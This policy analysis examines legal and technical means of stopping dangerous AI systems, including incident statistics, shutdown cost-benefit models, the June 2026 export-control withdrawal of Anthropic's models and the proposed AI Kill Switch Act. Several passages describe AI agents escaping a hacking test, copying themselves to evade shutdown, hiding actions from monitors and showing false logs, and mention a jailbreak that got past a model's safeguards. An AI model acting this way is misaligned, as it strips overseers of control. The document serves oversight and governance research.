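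If a dangerous system had spread around the world, the remaining options would be extreme. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue system. The first two would disable the communications and payments that officials were trying to protect. When nobody can regain control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead recommends investing in resilience, so that the AI has fewer systems to attack. For example, a water company can limit the damage if it is able to disconnect its pumps from the network and work them by hand.

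### What stopped AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of AI harms gives some idea of how often anyone manages to stop an AI system. He drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

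In 972 of these, or 80%, there was no stop. A stop counts only if it comes before the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, which was too late to count as a stop.

People and institutions initiated most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

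In 340 of the cases where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have used an existing means of stopping it. In the other 632, such a means was possible but nobody had put it in place. Perez found that 506 of these lacked a legal or institutional power and 126 lacked the technology. For AI agents the pattern reversed, with the technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. This sample is small and contains more vehicles and robots than software agents, so it is weak evidence about agents like those at Hugging Face. Perez found only two systems in the whole collection that resisted being stopped, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer.

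The classification has weaknesses too. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had mostly fixed in advance, and decided cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five. Two models can therefore make the same mistake, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text.

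The count of missing legal powers also depends on one of his rules, which treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although no reliable technology exists to screen them out beforehand. Classifying them as a technical gap would make the result much less lopsided. The finding that most recorded harms were not stopped is more robust, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise that share to about 86%.

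### How dependence weakens a switch

Switching off an AI system can be too disruptive even when the switch works perfectly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt many companies' work overnight. The electricity system may also come to depend on AI. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it increasingly likely that AI will transform how operators run the grid. If a model balanced supply and demand and nobody could take over, switching it off might cause the blackout that officials were trying to prevent.

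Suppose that stopping a model costs C and prevents harm H with probability p. The stop saves p × H on average, so it is worthwhile only when p is greater than C/H. If H is $10 billion and C is $1 billion, officials need to be more than 10% confident that a stop would prevent the harm. If customers' growing reliance on the model raises C to $4 billion, officials need to be more than 40% confident, so evidence that once justified a stop may no longer be enough even though the model is no safer.

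The probability p combines the chance that the model would cause the harm if it kept running with the chance that the stop would work. If the stop reaches every copy only half the time, officials need to be twice as sure of the danger as they would if it always did.

| Cost of stopping, with H at $10 billion | Required certainty of danger if the stop always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
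| $0.5 billion | 5% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 20% |
| $4 billion | 40% | 80% |
| $6 billion | 60% | Stopping never pays |

The calculation is incomplete because nobody can put a reliable price on deaths or a failed election, and stopping the system may itself cause deaths, for example among hospital patients. Officials who particularly fear a catastrophe might reasonably act at a lower probability than the calculation implies. It also doesn't account for who would be harmed by stopping the system and who would be harmed by leaving it running.

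It also treats the choice as now or never, although officials can often wait for better evidence. But copies of the model may spread while they wait, making a shutdown less likely to work. If C is $2.5 billion, for example, p has to exceed 25%. Suppose that today officials think there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and a shutdown has a 90% chance of working, which makes p 27%. If by tomorrow they think the chance of danger is 60%, but a shutdown has only a 40% chance of working, p falls to 24% and the shutdown is no longer worth its cost.

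### Making a stop cheaper

A fallback system lowers C, the cost of a stop, by shortening the disruption. If losing a model costs its users $100 million a day and they need 40 days to replace it, the stop costs $4 billion. A tested substitute that takes over after ten days cuts the cost to $1 billion and lowers the confidence needed to justify the stop from 40% to 10%. A fallback also makes a malicious shutdown less damaging, which weakens saboteurs and bullying suppliers.

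The usual substitutes for an AI system that has been stopped are another company's model, older software or manual work. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to start by listing where they use AI, which providers they rely on and what data and systems are connected to it. He adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. A second model may share the first one's flaw, such as obeying hidden text in a referral letter, or run in the same data centre. It may also lack the capacity if every hospital in the country switches to it at once. Manual work avoids these problems but is slower. A hospital could test its fallback by switching off its agents for an hour on a quiet day.

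Staged restriction lowers C by stopping only part of what a system does. Perez gives the example of the American road safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas, which was a software update that added warnings and limits to the Autosteer function. Every car stayed on the road. AI developers can do something similar, as Anthropic does when its public model Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government's directive had led the company to withdraw Fable 5 completely, and when it restored the model on 1 July 2026, it had added a filter against the trick that prompted the directive.

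A hospital might first require a doctor to approve every prescription its AI agents draft, then remove the agents' access to prescribing, and halt the model only if that failed. Suppose such a restriction costs $300 million across all the model's users and would prevent a $10 billion harm half the time. It is worth imposing if officials think the harm is more than 6% likely without it, a much lower probability than they would need to justify a complete shutdown costing $4 billion.

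Shutting down an agent in steps works better when it is making mistakes than when it is trying to escape. A hospital's agent that lost its access to prescribing could take this as a warning and copy itself before the next step. Engineers who suspect an agent is trying to escape would do better to cut its network connection first, while the hospital moves to its fallback.

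## Who can legally order an AI system stopped today

A government that wants to stop an AI system usually has to order the company running it to do so. Few countries have a law written for such an order, and the United States has none. In June 2026 its Commerce Department still brought about the worldwide withdrawal of two frontier models in less than five hours, using rules meant for exports.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

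Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer networks could use it. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

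Accounts differ on what the government first asked Anthropic to do. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. The administration says it asked Anthropic to take them down voluntarily within 24 hours and the company refused, according to Digital Today, citing Politico.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg saw the letter, and Business Standard carried its report. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way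 to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. That let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other partners, including international ones. Foreign defenders therefore waited longer than some American ones for Mythos 5, the version best suited to finding flaws in their networks.

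There is little evidence of how much the withdrawal hurt users abroad. The best-documented complaint comes from Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion told a court the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is probably an exaggeration, since Anthropic's older models stayed available and Legion had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. But The National Law Review warned companies that a substitute model might need new checks before use. A foreign hospital that relied on one of these models for prescribing would have had a few hours to find a replacement, because of a dispute in which its government had no say.

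### What officials feared and what Anthropic disputed

Most officials who explained the decision spoke anonymously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. They also accused it of not honouring an executive order on AI and cybersecurity Trump had signed on 2 June. The administration had first threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had ended the company's access without needing the threat. Nolan (2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the letter.

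Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company believed the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws Anthropic saw were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that in the one case where Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a flaw, every model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It argued that if regulators applied this standard to every developer, none could release a new frontier model.

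Those were Anthropic's own tests, and the company wanted its product back. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. She had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and said Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day.

It is also unclear what the government had agreed to before the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. Two days before Axios published that claim, a source close to the company had told Axios only that officials had been notified and did not object. That could mean they approved the release or that they had not read the notice.

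If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal prevented very little, because an attacker could have switched to another model the same evening. Officials could not have known this on the first day, and Anthropic had a financial interest in playing down the warning, so a short precautionary stop was defensible. Withholding the reasons is harder to justify, because Anthropic had to infer which flaw to fix and customers could not judge how long they would need a substitute. Anthropic eventually added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often than before.

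### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce never published the letter, and as late as October Perez said its legal basis was unstated. But Bloomberg reported that the letter cited export-control laws, and Mayer Brown identified two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Commerce can do this by letter to a single company, without first publishing a rule.

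The second provision fits the order badly. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that it concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas Lutnick barred all foreign nationals. His order therefore covered people such as a Canadian programmer in Toronto, who poses no obvious risk to American military secrets. The letter also did not explain how a foreign intelligence service might use the models. The essay adds that Anthropic might have been able to rely on an exception for widely distributed software.

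Mayer Brown raises a more basic doubt about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters think current law does not cover it, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm existing powers. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

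In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

Legion sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The controls ended a week later, which left the judge little to cancel. Even if they had stayed in place, Legion would have faced a difficult case, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the statute that normally governs court review of federal agencies. A challenger therefore generally has to show that Commerce violated the constitution or acted wholly outside its powers.

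### How far the June case can be generalised

The case is strong evidence that a government can stop a widely used model within hours without a statute written for that purpose. The letter worked so fast because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to obey. Few executives would refuse, since the export-control act allows prison sentences of up to 20 years. Such a letter would have achieved little against an open-weight model.

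The full withdrawal was also a side effect of an order aimed at foreigners. If developers start checking nationality, the same order would leave American customers connected, and so would not stop a dangerous agent run by an American company in Virginia.

The letter also influenced other developers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order, and Perez reports that it complied under protest. Someone familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not dare cross the White House. Trump's order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government, and expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to require one company to get a licence. Anthropic says the government should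 be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

### Other American emergency powers

Several older laws let American officials seize, redirect or close things in an emergency. Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind. The export-control speed in the table comes from a real case involving an AI model. The other speeds are estimates of how fast an official could act if the legal conditions were met.

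| Power | Trigger | Who orders it | Speed | Review | Fit to an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Security risk from foreign access | Commerce Secretary | Hours | Narrow court review | Good for hosted models, but aimed at foreign users |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | President | Hours to days | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto | Poor for a domestic system |
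| Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | President or a department | Days | Courts | Better at keeping a service running |
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wired networks, war or the threat of war | President | Hours | Courts, probably afterwards | Very blunt and untested |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Energy Secretary | Hours | Rehearing, then an appeals court | Designed to connect, not disconnect |
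| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Attack on the grid, declared by the president | Energy Secretary | Hours | Rehearing, then an appeals court | Possible if the AI is attacking the grid |
| Court injunction | A legal claim and a threat of irreparable harm | Judge | Hours to weeks | Appeal | Flexible, but depends on evidence and a defendant |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act underlies most American sanctions, including those on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. Once the president has declared an emergency, he can prohibit dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. This power could cover a Chinese company's model, or an American cloud company that rents machines to a foreign group. The Act would be a strained basis for stopping an American AI agent on American machines, because the threat has to come at least substantially from abroad.

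The act also has an exception for "informational materials" and personal communications. In 2020, Trump used the act to try to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because of this exception. A company could argue that the exception also protects a chatbot's answers. That argument looks weaker for an agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers, since Congress did not mean to protect stolen passwords.

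The Defense Production Act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers and to allocate scarce goods and services. Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude, which is the opposite of ordering a system stopped. An inventive lawyer might argue that the president can stop a dangerous system by allocating its data centre's computers to another task, but no government has tried this. The act would be more useful to a hospital that had lost its AI model, because officials could make another supplier serve it first.

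Section 706 of the Communications Act is the closest American law to an off-switch for the internet. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication. A lesser emergency is enough for radio. An agent causing blackouts on its own would not obviously amount to a threat of war, though a president could claim that it did if he suspected a foreign state was behind it. If he could use the section to cut off one data centre, he could also use it to cut off a city. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authority for forcing a network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both.

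### Electricity law points the wrong way

The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department act quickly in an emergency, but Congress designed these powers to keep electricity flowing. Under section 202(c), the department can order temporary connections and make power stations generate during a war or an emergency. In 2025 it used the section to keep a Michigan power station open, although state and federal regulators had already concluded that customers did not need it. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the litigation that followed. If officials can call that an emergency, they might also try to use the section to order a disconnection. A utility would have reason to object, since the section refers to connecting facilities and delivering power.

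Section 215A of the Federal Power Act comes closer to authorising a shutdown. After the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time, and can renew them. A "malicious act using electronic communication" can qualify as such an emergency. If an AI agent were attacking grid operators from a known data centre, the secretary might order the local utility to disconnect the building. The data centre's owner could argue that software has no malice, or that the secretary can regulate only the grid, not its customers. The section would not help if the agent were attacking hospitals but not the grid.

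Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system quickly. According to Heatmap, electricity rules make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. State rules generally let a utility disconnect a customer without notice if the wiring is dangerous, but the wiring at a data centre running a rogue agent may be safe. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to be ready to cut their power use on the grid operator's orders, but only when electricity is running short. Some sites will therefore have equipment for a fast cutoff that officials have no legal power to use against an AI system.

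The Brown researchers concentrate on mid-sized emergencies because the lack of legal authority matters more there. If an AI system threatened millions of lives, officials would probably cut the power and deal with the lawsuits later. A utility manager is much less likely to risk lawsuits over a few hundred hacked organisations.

### Asking a judge

Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route when companies will not act voluntarily. If an AI agent entered a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the company running the agent under the federal computer-crime statute, which lets victims of unauthorised access seek an injunction. In an extreme case, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing the other side. The order lasts 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get a longer injunction, the hospital has to show at a hearing, among other things,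 that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

In 2010, at Microsoft's request, a federal judge in Virginia ordered 277 internet addresses cut off because criminals were using them to control Waledac, a network of hijacked computers. The criminals did not learn of the order until it took effect. A judge could similarly order a data centre to switch off particular machines to stop an AI agent.

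But Microsoft had time to prepare its case, and Waledac could not contest it. In the Brown researchers' example, the company running the agent has false logs that show nothing wrong. A judge who saw those logs would reasonably want to hear from the company before shutting down its business. That hearing protects an innocent company, but it also gives a harmful agent time to copy itself. A court order also needs somebody who can carry it out. A court can order the owner to stop an agent in a case of misuse or ordinary malfunction, but in a loss of control the owner may have no more power over the agent than the judge has.

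### Europe's stop button

The European Union has the most detailed law, but no official can use it to halt a running AI system within hours. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. High-risk systems are those the act treats as a serious danger to health, safety or rights. The person who oversees such a system can press the button, and under Article 26 the organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think the system is dangerous. Perez points out that no public authority can press the button or order anyone else to.

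These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A hospital may well have a stop button before then, but the AI Act does not yet require its supplier to provide one.

National authorities also control what companies may sell and keep in service. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling systems that customers already use. If the company does not comply, the authority must act itself. This process suits a biased hiring program or a faulty scanner, but three weeks is a long time if an AI agent is changing prescriptions.

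The European Commission deals with general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that ignores the demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 is the only binding provision Perez found that applies to a general-purpose model itself. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop an agent in the United States from attacking a Belgian power company.

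The act also divides responsibility in a way that could slow an emergency stop. If a software firm substantially modifies a high-risk medical system that another company built and still runs, the firm becomes the legal provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original company then owes it mainly information and technical access, so the duty to act may rest with a firm that cannot reach the servers. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities within deadlines of two to 15 days, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

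European officials can move faster under other laws. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. It restored the service four weeks later after making changes the authority had asked for. As with Lutnick's letter, officials stopped an AI service using a law about something other than AI, and the company negotiated to restore it. But the Italian authority published its reasons, and its order covered only people in Italy.

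### South Korea and China

South Korea has the most direct power on paper. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a provision that dates from 2020, lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Unlike Lutnick's export powers, this power does not depend on who is using the system or where they live.

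The act's main weakness is that companies do not have to build a shutdown function. The science minister can only recommend one, so an agency could lawfully demand that a hospital's supplier activate a function that does not exist, and the supplier would probably have good cause to refuse. The act also does not put any one agency in charge. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency, since two ministries could send the supplier contradictory requests. Requiring a danger to life or health limits abuse somewhat, but it also excludes an AI system that is disabling payments or an electoral roll. South Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after finding that one has occurred.

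China's rules mainly concern the content that AI services provide to the public. Under measures issued in 2023, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. Rules for AI companions and other human-like services, in effect since 15 July 2026, go somewhat further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Investigators would need those records, and Perez found no comparable requirement in the other laws he examined.

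The Chinese measures close a service to the public but do not address an agent still running on a company's servers. Officials can probably do more in practice than the measures provide for, since few Chinese companies would wait for the formal warnings before obeying a regulator. But citizens would find it hard to challenge a power that works because companies are afraid to refuse.

### Seven laws out of forty

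Perez examined forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and a California statute.

The California statute qualifies only loosely. It requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps working for everyone else. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is much closer to what an emergency would require. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can order a suspension themselves. Only the Vietnamese law, the EU's act and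 the older of the two South Korean acts provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

The ratio of seven to forty makes the gap look larger than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on much the same problem, companion chatbots, and twelve are international agreements, technical standards or corporate policies, most of which were never meant to bind anyone. Counting the chatbot laws as one and leaving out those twelve gives seven out of sixteen. Perez also left out laws that are not specifically about AI, such as the export rules that stopped Fable 5 and the privacy law that stopped ChatGPT in Italy. The survey is good evidence that lawmakers have rarely planned for stopping AI, but weaker evidence that governments are unable to do it.

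His more troubling finding is that none of the seven laws covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips inside them or their electricity supply, and none provides for halting an agent at several of these points at once. The laws often leave a company to judge whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop, and they barely address when a system may start again. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the officials who had stopped them, with no published rule on what would be enough.

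## Proposed laws that would create a shutdown power

The export order of June 2026 took two models off the market without any law about dangerous AI. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Several bills in Congress would supply parts of that framework. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, deals most directly with stopping a system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

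### Who falls under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets two financial tests. The computing power used to develop the AI system must be worth more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

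The training-cost test depends on cloud prices, which tend to fall. A model that would cost $150 million to train today would drop below the threshold if prices halved, although it would be no safer. The revenue test is unclear about new models. If it counts revenue from one particular model, Fable 5 would have been outside the bill when Anthropic released it in June, because it had earned nothing the year before. If it counts revenue from all of a company's large models, Anthropic would have qualified easily.

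The secretary could close such gaps, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary could also use this power to extend the law to much smaller companies without going back to Congress.

### What the secretary could order, and when

The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three kinds require no damage: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

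The bill defines that last term much more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. A system meets the bill's definition if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are serious, such as disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or getting hold of its own weights. But an airline's agent that gave unauthorised refunds to keep customers happy would arguably fit the definition too.

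The Homeland Security secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block the order. The order could require a company to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

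Lieu's office says that the bill would establish a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown, but the text is weaker. When writing rules about what companies must be able to do, the secretary only has to consider requiring milder measures, which include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but again only when writing the rules. An emergency order has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which doesn't require the secretary to consider the harm the shutdown itself would cause, such as harm to hospitals that rely on the model.

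### What happens after an order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake, but it also means that somebody has to guard a dangerous model.

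| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident it has discovered | 15 days |
| Company carries out an order | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Secretary reports to Congress | None |
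| Order expires | None |

Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and if the secretary fails to answer within five days, the request is denied. The report to Congress has to explain the determination, name the company and list the actions ordered, but it has no deadline, so a secretary could send it long after the model had been shut down. The bill also gives no test for when a system may start again, a weakness it shares with the laws that Perez surveyed. Only the company can appeal, so a hospital that lost its prescribing system would depend on the developer to do so.

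Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, after notice and the chance of a hearing. A company that barely met the revenue test of $500 million a year would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would quickly ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to defy the secretary for weeks. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably worry the larger company more than the fine.

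Under an exception in the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form or a broken log, but a developer that discovers during an emergency that its off-switch does not work could argue that it has a month to repair it. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, although the department's rules could.

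### The bill in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, so he will have more influence over the agenda next year. But on 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which proposals could enter a final law.

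*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

A veto is plausible, though President Trump's best-known objections are to AI regulation in general, not to this bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September he dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).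 His administration has nevertheless already used a shutdown power, in June, when no statute restricted how it could do so.

### An intrusion that starts inside a test

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind two incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either.

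The bill's shutdown power can be triggered only by events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. A government lawyer could reasonably reply that a test is over once the agents are on someone else's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and a company facing a shutdown would rely on those words.

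Another obstacle for the government is that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, while most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale, so an order might have reached that model but not the research model. The order would also have come too late, because OpenAI discovered that it was responsible a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and would then have had 15 days to report.

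In the June dispute, Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but there was no report that the model had escaped control or done damage on the scale the bill requires. A known weakness does not meet the bill's requirement that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The emergency clause requires more than a credible risk, although it does allow an order before anyone is hurt if a system has already hidden something or resisted a shutdown.

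The exemption for tests sensibly avoids discouraging them. Testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown, and developers would have a reason to test less if each success could lead to an emergency order against the developer. Congress could keep the exemption but end it as soon as a test reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. Congress would also have to extend the law to unreleased models, or the law would not cover the main model in the July attack.

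### A modified open-weight model attacking a utility

Suppose a gang downloads an open-weight model, trains it further to attack industrial systems and runs it on rented machines. The modified agent gets into a water company's network and starts closing valves. This is the kind of attack the bill is meant to address, but the secretary has no suitable recipient for a shutdown order.

The gang is the operator, but it sells no service and earns far less than $500 million. If it wanted only to cause harm, not to make money, it might claim the exemption for non-commercial use, though a judge would surely resist that reading. The original developer might be covered if it also sold access to the model on its own servers. An order would then shut down those servers and cut off the developer's customers, while the gang's copy kept closing valves. The company that rents the gang its computers is best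 placed to stop the attack, but it probably does not "operate" an AI system merely by leasing them.

The bill requires the secretary to consider how developers make their weights available when the secretary updates the definitions. A rule could therefore cover more developers of open-weight models, and perhaps the cloud companies that host the models. Covering the cloud companies would help if they could identify the right machines, but covering developers would not, because no rule can give them control over a file on somebody else's disk. The useful steps for the water company would still be to disconnect its pumps and ask a judge for an order against whoever rents out the machines.

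### A secretary with a grudge

Suppose the founder of an AI company has spent the year attacking the president. Her company's model once hid an action from a customer's monitoring software, which is a covered incident even though nobody was hurt. Five days before an election, the secretary orders the company to shut the model down completely.

The company petitions within the hour. The secretary has until election day to answer, and not answering by then counts as a refusal. The two officials the secretary had to consult serve the same president. Congress will eventually receive a report. The founder's best hope is to go to court, and the bill does not clearly require her to wait for the secretary's answer first. Her lawyers would argue that a full shutdown is disproportionate to one harmless concealment and that the real motive was to punish speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

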